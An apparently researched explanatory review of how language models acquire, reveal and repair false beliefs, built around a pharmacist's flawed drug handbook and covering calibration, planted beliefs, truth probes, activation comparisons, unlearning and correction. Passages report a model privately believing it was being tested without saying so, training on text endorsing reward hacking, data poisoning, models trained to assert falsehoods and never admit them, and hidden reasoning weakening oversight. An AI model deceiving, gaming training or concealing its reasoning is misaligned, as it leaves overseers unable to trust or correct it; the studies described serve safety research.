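Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then told it what another model had supposedly answered and how accurate that model was. They measured Gemma's confidence from rescaled token probabilities rather than from confidence it stated.

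When the advice disagreed with Gemma's earlier answer and Gemma could not see that answer, its confidence changed about 2.6 times as much as Bayes' theorem required. Advice that agreed had almost exactly the right effect. The points at which Gemma became more likely to keep its answer than to switch show the same problem. An ideal reasoner would keep its answer whenever its confidence exceeded the adviser's accuracy.

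| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Confidence above which Gemma should keep its answer | Confidence above which it usually did |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

In the first row, the adviser was no more accurate than a coin toss, but it usually changed Gemma's answer when Gemma's confidence was below 77%.

Showing Gemma its own earlier answer had the opposite effect. Its confidence rose by about 21 percentage points even when the adviser gave no opinion, and it became much less likely to change its answer. An ordinary conversation includes the model's earlier answers, so both biases operate at once. In this experiment they partly cancelled out, leaving Gemma slightly overconfident after a disagreement. Kumaran and colleagues found similar biases in other models, including GPT-4o.

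A pharmacist who wants a model to reconsider an answer should therefore start a new conversation. She should also avoid saying which answer she favours, since the model may agree for that reason alone.

A model can become more confident even after reading arguments against its position. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They’ll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) held 60 policy debates between ten models and had each model privately estimate its chance of winning. The average estimate rose from 72.9% after the opening speeches to 83.3% at the end. In further debates, models faced copies of themselves and were told their chance of winning was exactly 50%, but their average estimate still rose from 50% to 57.1%. A debater's estimate of winning isn't a belief about a fact, and debaters have to keep arguing for their side. But two opponents' estimates should add up to 100%, so at least one side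 was overconfident.

Weak evidence also has inconsistent effects. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave two older models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, different kinds of evidence before asking them to answer a question and state their confidence. Both models were appropriately less confident when the evidence came from a less credible source. But on school maths problems, misleading evidence raised GPT-3.5-turbo's confidence from 74% to 93% while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. On science questions, an irrelevant passage lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's confidence from 85% to 71%, which was at least partly justified because its accuracy fell by a similar amount. GPT-4o became less confident when the evidence was misleading, but it was still far too confident on the maths problems.

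### How much should a warning change?

The planted-claim experiments don't show that the models irrationally ignored the simplest warning, "You were just finetuned on something false." That warning doesn't identify which of a model's vast number of beliefs is false.

Suppose a model is 90% confident in an answer, and let c be the chance that the warning refers to that answer. If it does, the answer is wrong. The new confidence should then be

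0.9 × (1 − c).

If c is 10%, confidence should fall from 90% to 81%, and the model should still give the same answer. Confidence should drop below 50% only if c is more than about 44%. The researchers asked about the planted claim immediately after the warning, which strongly suggested that the warning referred to that claim but didn't prove it. The judge recorded only the answer, so the result would have been the same for a model that lowered its confidence from 90% to 55% as for one that stayed at 90%.

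The evidence that models fail to use warnings properly is much stronger where the warning was specific. The longer notices on the training documents listed the false claims, so it was clear which claims to disbelieve. The models recognised those documents as false when asked, yet still learned from them. Guo's models received an exact reliability figure but didn't use it properly.

A better test for the handbook would ask for stated confidence and vary the size of the reported flaw. The pharmacist would have to tell the model which pairs the handbook covered, because it probably can't remember where it learned each answer. If the model accepted what she said and the handbook was its only evidence on those pairs, the correct results would be:

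| What the pharmacist says about the handbook | Confidence on handbook pairs | Confidence on other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 90% |
| 10% of its entries are wrong | 90% | 90% |
| 30% of its entries are wrong | 70% | 90% |
| 50% of its entries are wrong | 50% | 90% |

The second row is useful because a model that states 90% confidence has no reason to change it when warned that 10% of the entries are wrong. If it became less confident anyway, it would be reacting to being warned rather than to the content of the warning. The last column would reveal a model that responded to any criticism by sounding less sure about everything.

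### From planted beliefs to real ones

Twenty-four planted claims are a small sample, and each had unusually strong support in the training data. The model was trained on thousands of documents that repeated the same detailed story, whereas a rare drug pair might appear in a single line of one handbook. A warning may more easily correct a belief learned from so little text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) also found that training on a narrow subject leaves traces in a model's internal activations, which is another reason to be careful about treating planted beliefs as ordinary ones.

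The technique doesn't always change a model as deeply as its users hope. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents which said that exploiting loopholes in training tasks was compatible with good behaviour, because it helped developers find and fix them. The researchers wanted to stop the model from becoming misaligned in other ways when it learned to exploit such loopholes, but the documents didn't prevent this. A plain fact about baking temperatures may be easier to instil than an attitude like this one.

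*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* warns that a model with a planted belief may still be playing a role. Slocum and colleagues have some evidence against this. They told a model that hadn't been trained on the false claims to pretend they were true, and it stopped doing so when instructed to examine its beliefs or when a false answer would have caused real harm. The trained models were much more likely to keep the moderately plausible claims in both situations. They may still have been playing a role they couldn't easily leave, but someone relying on their answers would be misled either way. The team's probes of the models' internal activations provide separate evidence.

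It is harder to say how far the results apply to current models. In model families ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters, planted beliefs were at least as strong in the larger models, and they were also strong in GPT-4.1. But the team had refined its method on Llama 3.3 70B, and some other models adopted the claims less fully. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may be better at either questioning or defending what they learned, because they act on their beliefs more coherently and can reason for far longer than 1,200 tokens.

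## Finding false beliefs without relying on the model's word

Someone who doubts what a model says about its beliefs can look for other evidence. A user can watch how the model uses a fact, a researcher with access can examine its internal activations, and a developer who kept an earlier version can compare the two. These methods can reveal beliefs that direct questions miss and show how much a false belief affects the model's other work. They don't show whether a belief is true, so the pharmacist still needs an independent source to identify the false ones.

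### A game that turns answers into decisions

Tian and Rizoiu tested whether a false claim that a model repeats also affects its decisions. They trained eight open models, with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters, on text that included 1,000 false statements about each target country, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". They trained control models on the same text, but with the true capital in those statements. All the models then played a guessing game that had not appeared in their training.

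1. A board shows eight cities, including the true capital, the false one and six others. Each city has a code of seven ones and zeros.
2. For each position in the code, the researchers ask the model whether the country's capital is among the four cities with a 1 in that position. The model does not see the board or know that its answers will lead to a decision.
3. A fixed rule picks the city whose code is closest to the model's seven answers.

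Any two codes differ in four positions, so one wrong answer can't change the result. The false capital beats the true one only if the model's answers favour it on at least three of the four questions where their codes differ, or on two if it also wins a tie-break.

When Tian and Rizoiu tested the falsely trained models directly, by comparing how probable each model found the two capitals, the models preferred the false one 95.8% to 100% of the time. In the game, the false capital came up only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did for the controls. Four of the eight models show the range:

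| Model | Prefers the false capital when asked directly | False capital chosen in the game (control → falsely trained) | True capital chosen in the game (control → falsely trained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |

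A belief has to show across different uses, so most of these models had learned to say "Berlin" without fully believing it. The game understates the effect because its code corrects some wrong answers. On single questions that separated the two capitals, the smallest Qwen model favoured the false one 42.4% of the time, compared with 27% to 29% for truthfully trained models. That difference is much larger than most in the table, but 42.4% is still far from 100%.

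The false claims that Slocum and colleagues planted spread much further. The researchers asked questions that depended on a claim without mentioning it, and the trained models' answers often fitted the false claim. To test the false baking temperature, they asked about heat safety in commercial kitchens and had the model estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast its ovens wear out. A model trained on the false law of gravity also changed its estimate of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars.

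The difference may come from the training text. Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents were a key reason their planted claims spread so far, while Tian and Rizoiu built their false statements from templates. If the text does explain the difference, a handbook that only lists pairs of drugs might train a model to recite its entries more than to use them. The model could then call a dangerous pair safe when asked, yet avoid prescribing the two drugs together. Relying on this would be unwise, since models can also learn correct facts about a drug without using them.

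### When the direct answer is right but the decision is wrong

A model can also pass the direct test and still make worse decisions. After 500 false statements, two small Qwen models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Those 15 cases produced 26 of the 63 games in which the smaller model switched from the true capital to the false one, and 12 of the 18 in which the larger model did. Two truthfully trained models differed from each other in this way in an average of only 3 games at the smaller size and 1.5 at the larger.

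The direct test missed this because it recorded only which capital the model preferred, not by how much. In the smaller model, the true capital's lead in average log-probability fell from 18.4 to 0.15 in the cases that passed and from 16.4 to −0.30 in the cases that failed. The false training did almost the same damage in both groups, and measuring the size of the preference, as Churina and colleagues did, would have shown this.

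Testing only for the planted falsehood misses other damage. Training on false statements lowered Gemma-2-9B's rate of correct choices by 26.4 points but raised its rate of choosing the false capital by only 10.3. Most of the extra errors were choices of a third city, which can happen when some of a model's answers fit the true capital and others fit the false one. A model with conflicting information about two drugs might also make a mistake that doesn't resemble anything in the handbook.

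A model trained on the bushfire posts also often claimed in open-ended tasks that there had been arrests for arson. The claim was most common in public briefings, appearing in seven of nine, compared with none of the controls' briefings.

Tian and Rizoiu then asked the models how many people police had charged over deliberately lit fires, and checked whether the number in each reply exceeded 50 and whether it exceeded 100. The true figure, 24, exceeds neither. As training continued, the models trained on the false posts gave the false figure of 183 less often, down from 22 of 48 replies to 3. Yet wrong results on the two checks rose from 78 of 96 to 86, because the models gave other numbers that were also too high. The false posts can't explain all of these errors, since models trained on neutral text got 68 of 96 wrong. Models trained on corrected posts got 48 wrong.

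A pharmacist can run a simple version of this test without special access to the model. She could ask it to plan treatment for a patient who already takes one drug from a handbook pair, and see whether it adds the other. The result is harder to interpret than in the experiments because she has no truthfully trained copy of the model to compare it with, but she can at least set similar tasks with drug pairs that the handbook didn't cover.

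### Truth probes

Researchers who can read a model's activations can test whether it internally treats a statement as true, whatever it says. They usually do this with a *truth probe*. Slocum and colleagues built theirs in four steps.

1. They took 200 general-knowledge questions, added a right or a wrong answer to each, and gave them to the model.
2. They recorded the model's activations at one layer, at the last token of each statement.
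3. They fitted a classifier that gives the probability that a statement is true as

   P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b)),

   where a is the list of activations and the training sets the weights w and the constant b.
4. They checked that the classifier also worked on other collections of simple true and false statements.

They then applied the probe to the planted claims. They turned each test question into two statements, one with the planted answer and one with the true answer. They counted a falsehood as believed only when the probe classed the planted statement as true and the true one as false. This happened most of the time, except with the absurd claims.

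The probe also registered the false claim as true in models that had only read it in their system prompt. Those models often dropped the claim when challenged, so the probe evidently detects what a model is treating as true at the moment, not how firmly the model believes it.

An ordinary truth probe can't pick out the handbook's wrong entries if the model believes them, because a good probe will class them as true. The probe is more useful for catching a model that says one thing while treating another as true, as many of Ren and colleagues' models may have done under pressure.

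Slocum and colleagues also tried a stricter kind of probe, which looks for any consistent difference between planted falsehoods and true statements. They planted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in one smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 subjects on which they had not trained it. They trained each probe on 59 of these 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one. The probes identified most of the planted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones: every claim about events after the model's training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events.

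This is discouraging for the handbook, because plausible errors matter most there. A wrong entry about two obscure drugs looks like a right one. If the handbook was the model's only source for such entries, it learned the right and wrong ones from the same kind of line, and there is no obvious reason why its activations should distinguish them. A probe has a better chance where the model also read accurate leaflets. A researcher could test this by training a probe on some of the 100 pairs that the pharmacist has already checked and seeing whether it finds the wrong entries among the rest. But only about 30 of the 100 entries are wrong, which is too few for a failure to prove much.

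### What a probe may really detect

A probe may separate planted falsehoods from true statements even if the model doesn't disbelieve the falsehoods, because the probe could be detecting signs of artificial training. Machine-written documents use different words from ordinary web pages, so a claim learned from them might leave different traces in the model whether or not the model accepts it.

Slocum and colleagues planted the 20 true claims partly to guard against probes that merely detect artificial training, since such probes would wrongly flag the planted truths as well. When the team left these truths out, the probes caught more of the false claims about earlier events. This suggests that artificial training leaves a signal, and that a probe will use it unless its own training discourages this.

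The control doesn't remove the problem entirely. When the team broke one of the stricter probes into simpler components, some responded to hypothetical scenarios and others to how normal a text seemed. The first kind might mean that the model stores planted claims as something like suppositions. The second probably comes from the words of surprise very common in the synthetic documents, and Slocum and colleagues point out that this needn't indicate disbelief.

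### Errors that stated confidence missed

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) compared probes with models' stated confidence. They gave small Qwen and Llama models multi-step arithmetic problems. In some conversations, they replaced one of the model's earlier results with a wrong one, for example by adding 1 or multiplying by 10, and carried the error through to later steps.

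A probe distinguished the altered conversations from the clean ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.98 for every model and above 0.91 on kinds of error it had not been trained on. The models' words gave almost no sign of the errors. In 258 conversations each, models in their ordinary mode never expressed doubt unprompted. When required to give a confidence score, the models used only the two ends of the scale, and answers with high scores were wrong about as often as answers with low ones.

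This resembles Ferrara's finding that probes could detect alterations the models failed to report. But the probe is less useful in practice than it seems, because it detected errors in an earlier step and did no better than guessing at whether the final answer was wrong (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53). When the model redid the wrong step, the probe flagged far fewer errors, yet the final answers were no more accurate. The models also solved only 23% to 31% of the unaltered problems.

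Goel and colleagues put their errors in the conversation, not the training data. A model that has learned arithmetic can compare a wrong multiplication result with what it learned. But a false handbook entry in the training data is part of what the model learned, and it may not conflict with anything else the model learned. So the study shows that a model's activations can contain information about errors that its stated confidence doesn't reflect, but it doesn't show that this is true of errors learned in training.

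### Why it is hard to establish what a model believes

We usually infer what people and animals believe from what they do and what they want. If a hungry dog runs to the kitchen, it probably believes there is food there. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that this works badly for language models because nobody is sure what they want, if they want anything. In a conversation, a model's only actions are also its words. If it contradicts itself, it is unclear which statement reflects its belief.

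In the paper, researchers at Google DeepMind give an example in which belief and role play look much the same. They told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model. It was then very difficult to get Gemini to admit to being Gemini. When the prompt gave it a more far-fetched character, a simple request to stop role-playing almost always worked. Telling Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen also didn't have the same effect as telling it that it was Qwen. The researchers conclude that the first prompt probably changed what Gemini believed about itself.

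Planting a belief doesn't avoid this difficulty, since researchers have only the same tests to check whether the planting worked. The paper also says there may not always be an exact answer about what a model believes. Someone who says they left their keycard at home may not have a definite belief about whether it is on the bed or in a coat pocket. The models that preferred Berlin in a sentence and Paris in the game may likewise have had no single belief about the capital of France.

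This matters less to the pharmacist than to a philosopher, because the pharmacist needs to know what the model will do in the tasks she gives it. A test that closely resembles those tasks is better evidence of that than a probe.

### Comparing the model before and after training

Suppose a developer added the handbook in an update and still has the earlier version of the model. The simplest comparison is to ask both versions about the 200 handbook pairs and look up the answers that changed.

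Say that the earlier version was right on 160 pairs, while the new one repeats the handbook and is right on 140. If the handbook's errors are unrelated to the earlier version's, the results would be:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version right | 112 | 48 |
| Earlier version wrong | 28 | 12 |

The two versions disagree on 76 pairs, and looking up those 76 would find 48 of the 60 errors. It would miss the other 12, which are on pairs that both versions got wrong. Looking up 76 pairs at random would find only about 23 errors.

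Some answers will change for reasons that have nothing to do with the handbook. Tian and Rizoiu allowed for this by training two truthful models, A and B, that differed only in their random seed. If P is the falsely trained model, and T(X, Y) is the share of games in which model X chose the true capital and model Y the false one, the effect of the false training is

T(A, P) − ½ [T(A, B) + T(B, A)].

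The second term is how often two truthful models differ in this way by chance.

A developer who doesn't know what the suspect training covered can't choose the questions. In that case, comparing activations may reveal the subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* does this by running both versions of a model on 10,000 pieces of text that have nothing to do with the training. For each of the first five tokens, it averages the difference

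δ = (activations after training) − (activations before training)

over all the texts. The researchers then translate the average difference into the words it most resembles. They also add an enlarged copy of it to the trained model's activations while the model writes, which pushes the text towards whatever the training was about. For a model trained on false baking advice, the method produced words such as "culinary". When the researchers asked that model for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it began to write about methods of baking cakes.

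The method was tested on 33 models with various kinds of narrow training, 20 of which had learned planted false facts. GPT-5 had to work out what each model had been trained on. With the activation differences and at most five questions to each model, it identified the general aim of the training for 91% of the models. Without the differences, it did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. It identified most of the details for 30% of the models with the differences and 1% without them. For a planted false fact, identifying the general aim only meant naming the subject, such as baking, so the method is better at showing which subjects to check for false beliefs than at identifying the beliefs themselves.

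The method also depends on the training being narrow. The researchers think the trace is a form of overfitting, in which training on documents about a single subject biases the model toward that subject in every context. Adding one ordinary web page for every ten synthetic documents weakened the trace considerably. With equal numbers, GPT-5 could no longer reliably name even the subject. Slocum and colleagues used equal numbers in their main experiments, so this method would probably have missed most of their planted beliefs.

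The broad training that turns a model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. A handbook that was one book among millions in the pretraining data would presumably leave none, and there would be no earlier version of the model to compare with. The method could help a developer who had updated a model by training it on a batch of medical reference books and little else.

### Turning activations into text

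A probe can detect only what researchers trained it to detect. A newer kind of tool describes a model's activations in ordinary language, so it might reveal a belief that nobody had thought to test for.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes such a tool, built at Anthropic from two copies of the model under study. The first copy turns a set of activations into a written description. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activations. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original, so the description has to contain information about the activations.

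Anthropic used the tool to help examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In some cases it indicated that Claude believed it was being tested but had not said so, and other methods supported this. However, the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful or even understandable, so a description could help the second copy reconstruct the activations and still mislead a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions became more informative during training, which is encouraging but doesn't show how often any one description is right.

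Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A false belief could therefore affect its answer without appearing in the text. Lindsey says this loss of visible reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect a model's activations directly.

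## Correcting the beliefs and the confidence

The pharmacist now knows that the model is overconfident about the handbook pairs, and she has correct answers for the 100 pairs she checked. She could use this to correct the model's confidence, so that she knows how much to trust each answer. Or she could pass it to someone who can correct the model's beliefs, so that it gives fewer wrong answers. Correcting the confidence is much easier because it doesn't require changing the model, but the model would still give all 60 wrong answers.

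### Adjusting the confidence

*Recalibration* replaces a model's stated confidence with the measured accuracy of answers given at that confidence. The simplest version applies the same conversion to every answer. The model is right on 860 of its 1,000 answers, so the pharmacist would read every "90%" as 86%. That figure is correct on average, but it is still 16 points too high for the handbook pairs and now 4 points too low for the other 800, which needed no correction.

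If she has a list of the handbook pairs, she can convert the two groups separately:

| Adjustment | Confidence on handbook pairs | Brier score there | Confidence on other pairs | Brier score there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.250 | 90% | 0.090 |
| One for all answers | 86% | 0.236 | 86% | 0.092 |
| One for each group | 70% | 0.210 | 90% | 0.090 |

No single confidence level can score better than 0.21 on the handbook pairs, because the 140 right answers and the 60 wrong ones all get the same 70%. To do better, she would have to find a feature the wrong entries share, such as involving recently approved drugs, and measure those pairs separately. Splitting the pairs this way would soon leave too few checked pairs in each group.

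Recalibration suits someone who can't change the model but can check some of its answers. They need a sample of checked answers, and a new sample whenever the model or its instructions change. They should also set aside some checked pairs to test whether the adjusted figures match the model's accuracy on a fresh sample. If the figures don't match, the recalibration has failed. An old adjustment can also do harm once the developer has repaired the model. If the repaired model was right on 190 of the 200 handbook pairs, a pharmacist who still read "90%" as 70% would underrate answers that were right 95% of the time.

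### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

A developer might prefer to teach the model to state its confidence more accurately in the first place. Yax and colleagues tried a similar approach with ten small open models. They gave the models multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic, and trained them to predict, before answering, how much probability they would put on the correct option. A probe read the prediction from each model's activations.

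Before this training, the models' stated confidence barely correlated with their accuracy (0.04). Afterwards, predictions from a probe correlated with accuracy at 0.73 on topics left out of the training. The improvement is large, though part of it may come from using a probe instead of the models' stated confidence.

What the models had learned depended on how similar the new questions were to the training questions. On similar ones, the predictions followed accuracy. On less familiar ones, they followed answer consistency more closely, which Yax and colleagues calculated from the model's probabilities as

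consistency = 1 − H / log M,

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities across them. Consistency is 1 when the model puts all its probability on one option, right or wrong, and 0 when it spreads its probability evenly.

On new medical topics, the predictions of a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the correlation with accuracy was stronger (0.99, compared with 0.84 for consistency). On many medical questions the model reliably chose the same wrong option, so its accuracy was close to zero, but it often predicted a high score. It never predicted less than 25%, the expected score for guessing among four options.

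These results suggest that the method won't catch a firmly learned falsehood. If the model gives "safe" a probability of 99% for a drug pair, its consistency is about 0.92 whether the pair is safe or dangerous, so a prediction based on consistency will be the same in both cases. Yax and colleagues didn't plant any false beliefs, but they similarly point out that a model may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, and that such errors may not be detectable from the inside.

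Including handbook pairs in the training could help if the developer marked the answers against an independent key. The model might then learn that it is right on about 70% of questions like these. But this would build the pharmacist's separate adjustment into the model, so it would need the same checked answers and still wouldn't identify the 60 errors. Larger models that reason before answering may do better, but Yax and colleagues tested neither larger models nor ones that reason first.

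### Choosing how to repair a belief

Most ways of correcting a belief change the model, so only its developer or someone who can train a copy can use them. An ordinary user can also use the last two in this table.

| Repair | When to use it | Main cost | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain without the bad data | The developer can find nearly all of it | A new training run | Old errors return, or the model guesses |
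| Unlearn the bad data | Retraining is too expensive, and the model probably knew the truth before | Damage to other knowledge | Reworded questions still bring out the falsehood |
| Train on corrections | Someone has the right answers | Looking up answers, and possible side effects | Direct answers are right but tasks go wrong |
| Edit single facts | The errors are few and known | Work on each fact | Related answers still assume the old fact |
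| Supply a trusted source with the question | The user can't change the model | A reliable source for every question | The answer departs from the source |
| Decline to answer | No reliable answer is available and errors are costly | Right answers lost with the wrong ones | Reworded questions still get answers, or safe topics get refusals |

### Removing the bad data

The most thorough repair is to delete the bad text and retrain the model from scratch. If the developer finds all of it, the new model isn't trained on the falsehoods, but it also doesn't learn what was true in the deleted text. For a rare drug pair that only the handbook covered, retraining removes the wrong belief without supplying a correct one, so the model may guess.

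Developers can seldom be sure that they have found all the flawed data. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, tested what happens when some is missed. They corrupted the training data of image classifiers in two ways. In the poisoning test, they added a small patch of white pixels to some images and gave them all the same wrong label. In the confusion test, they swapped the labels on half of the images in two classes, such as cats and dogs. They then simulated identifying between 10% and 100% of the corrupted images.

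The confusion fell steadily as more of the images were identified and removed before retraining. But retraining had no effect on the poisoning until at least 80% of the poisoned images had been removed, even though these made up only 1% of the training data. Until then, the remaining poisoned images were enough to teach the new model the same false association.

Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, attribute this difference to how regular the errors are. If the errors follow a pattern, the model can relearn it from a few leftover examples and will then apply it to other cases. If each error is arbitrary, a leftover example harms only the answer it concerns.

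The pharmacist's check found 30 of the handbook's 60 wrong entries. Suppose the developer deletes only those 30. If the errors are unrelated misprints, about 30 wrong answers should remain. If they come from one false rule, the model might learn the rule again from the other 30, and the deletion could achieve almost nothing. Deleting the whole handbook is safer, although copies of its entries would remain on websites.

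Someone who doesn't know which documents caused an error can try to find them. *Delta-Influence* (2024) describes a method for tracing a model's abnormal behaviour to the training examples responsible, starting from as little as one affected test case. The method succeeded against several poisoning attacks, but a false drug entry doesn't produce obviously abnormal behaviour, so someone must first discover that the answer is wrong.

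*Unlearning* changes a trained model to remove the influence of chosen data, without retraining it from scratch. One method that Goel and colleagues tested, Selective Synaptic Dampening, weakens the parameters that are unusually important for the bad examples. It removed the effect of the poisoning even when the researchers had identified only 10% of the poisoned images. However, it did not reduce the confusion between classes caused by swapped labels, and it lowered accuracy on unaffected images by about 9 points on one dataset and 3 on another. Goel and colleagues found that the poisoning depended heavily on a few parameters, while the confusion between classes was spread across more of them.

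Later methods overcome some of these limits. In *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024), removing poison reduced accuracy by an average of 1.41%, down from 5.68%. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues' method adds new neurons to the model, steers the influence of the corrupted data into them, and then removes or deactivates them. It was the only method they tested that did well on both patterned and arbitrary errors, whether many or few of the bad examples had been identified. *Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025) uses a small set of examples with the same kind of corruption instead of the original training data, so it could help someone who has a model but not its training text.

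These experiments are encouraging, but classifying images is very different from answering questions about drugs. An unlearning method that corrects the label of a cat picture can rely on thousands of correctly labelled cat pictures, while a language model may have no information about a rare drug pair beyond the flawed data.

### Forgetting a falsehood and recovering the truth

Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024), in *RESTOR*, tested whether unlearning methods could return language models to their original answers after training on false facts. They started with 1,051 facts about 50 famous people and trained models on passages that gave false versions, such as that Nelson Mandela was born in the United States. Each false fact appeared about 60 times. The unlearning methods then received the false passages but not the correct facts.

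Some well-known methods, including gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse to make the bad text less probable, made the models forget the falsehood without recovering the truth. Methods based on preferences, which train the model to treat the bad text as a dispreferred answer, recovered the truth in most cases. Recovery worked better for facts the model had been confident about before the false training, and when the passages used for unlearning contained little besides the false facts. A developer should therefore give the method only the wrong entries, not whole pages of the handbook.

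Unlearning may be a good choice for a well-known interaction that the model learned correctly before it was trained on the handbook. It can't recover what the model never learned, so it offers little for the rare pairs.

A model may also stop giving the false answer to one question while still giving it to another. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, wrote two sets of questions about the same scientific claims, some of which came from retracted papers. They applied unlearning with one set and tested the model on both.

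One method cut an OLMo model's exact recall of the retracted papers' claims from 88% to 45% on the questions used for unlearning, but only from 85% to 78% on the other set of questions. Paul and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly suppress particular wordings and leave the underlying claim in place.

One of their results is a partial exception. On a Llama model, another method reduced recall from 85% to 33% on the questions used for unlearning and from 76% to 13% on the others, so the forgetting carried over. But the model also lost some of what it knew from related papers, and its MMLU score fell from 65% to 51%. It seems to have forgotten the claims partly because it forgot a lot else. Anyone using unlearning should therefore test the model on both reworded questions and unrelated knowledge, since it can do well on one and badly on the other.

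### Training on the right answers

If someone has the correct facts, the developer can train the model on them directly, which is more promising than relying on further training on other text to remove the false ones. Tian and Rizoiu took models that had learned false capitals and trained them further on text that left out the affected countries. In one study, answers that began with the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165.

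Training on true statements restored the facts. In the main experiment, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters was first trained on text that replaced true capitals with false ones. After correction, it preferred the true capital in 96.4% to 100% of direct comparisons, a result that on its own would have made the repair look complete.

They then had the model play the game described earlier, in which a fixed rule uses the model's answers to yes/no questions about groups of cities to pick a capital. The corrected model's answers led to the true capital only 10.8% of the time, compared with 12.5% for choosing at random among the eight cities. Models that had never learned the falsehoods but received the same correction scored 88.4%.

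The correction seems to have caused this failure, because the falsely trained models had picked the true capital in 81% to 94% of games before it. The corrected models had not gone back to the false capitals, which they chose in only 25 of 825 games. In 696 of those 825 games, they answered every direct question about the country correctly but still lost. They answered "true" about half the time whether or not it was correct, so their true-or-false answers carried almost no information.

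Tian and Rizoiu conclude that correction restored the fact but not the decisions that depend on it. The result appeared in all three runs, but it comes from one small model and a training recipe that replaced every true statement about the affected capitals. In a second experiment, the training text mixed false statements with true ones. Correction then brought the accuracy of direct answers to about 99%, and game accuracy fell only from 88.8% to 82.7%. With Llama, correction lowered game accuracy even in models that had learned only true capitals, so the extra training can cause harm by itself.

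A developer who corrects the handbook entries should therefore test the model on treatment planning as well as direct questions, before and after the correction.

*Model editing* is a more targeted correction. It changes the parameters so that the model gives a chosen answer about a particular fact. Rezaei and colleagues note that editing methods need the correct facts, while unlearning doesn't. The pharmacist could provide them for the 100 pairs she had checked, but the roughly 30 errors among the other 100 would remain until someone checked those pairs too.

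An edit to one fact should also change the beliefs that depend on it. For example, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Position* that if a model learns that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan, it should reject the statement that the Meiji era fell in Japan's feudal period. They propose training models on groups of related questions and rewarding answers that are consistent with each other, which often requires no outside source of truth.

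Training for consistency could spread a correction, but it could also spread an error, since a model can become consistent by dropping the true beliefs that conflict with a false one. Pres and colleagues propose combining the consistency reward with ordinary training on correct data, which reduces this danger only where the data are in fact correct. For the handbook, it seems sensible to correct the entries from an independent source before training for consistency.

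### When training contradicts what a model believes

Correcting a model's belief means training it to say something it believes is false, which can have side effects well outside the subject of that belief. Researchers already knew that training a model on harmful advice in one area could make it *misaligned* in others, meaning that it behaves in ways its developers didn't intend. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) found in *Knowingly Wrong* that training on harmless false statements can also cause misalignment.

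Researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers in mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. A mildly wrong answer might place the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and an extremely wrong one might have it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. The more strongly the model initially disbelieved the answers, the more misaligned it became on unrelated questions. When the training errors were in mathematics, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% with the mildest errors to over 60% with the worst. General abilities hardly changed, so a standard test of them wouldn't have revealed the problem.

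Few developers would train a model on answers like those, so the researchers also changed one fact at a time. They chose 12 facts that the model already knew, such as the United Kingdom's vote to leave the European Union, and trained it on a false version of each. They framed each falsehood in two ways:

- In the *instructed* version, a model wrote the training answers under orders to answer incorrectly, using a given false claim, and never to admit that it was false.
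- In the *immersive* version, a model wrote them after reading a coherent account of a world in which the claim was true, along with its consequences.

The researchers removed these instructions before training, so the model saw only questions and answers. Both versions taught it to state the falsehood. The instructed version caused more misalignment for all 12 facts on one set of test questions and for 11 on another, where the two versions tied on the remaining fact.

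The difference seems to depend on whether the model came to believe what it was saying. A truth probe showed that the immersive version usually replaced the old belief, while the instructed version more often left it in place. Among the instructed models, misalignment was closely correlated with how far the true fact still outranked the false one inside the model, and was higher when the gap was larger. This is only a correlation across a few facts, and the one about Pluto didn't fit. But the pattern also appeared in the experiments that varied the degree of wrongness, which makes it more convincing.

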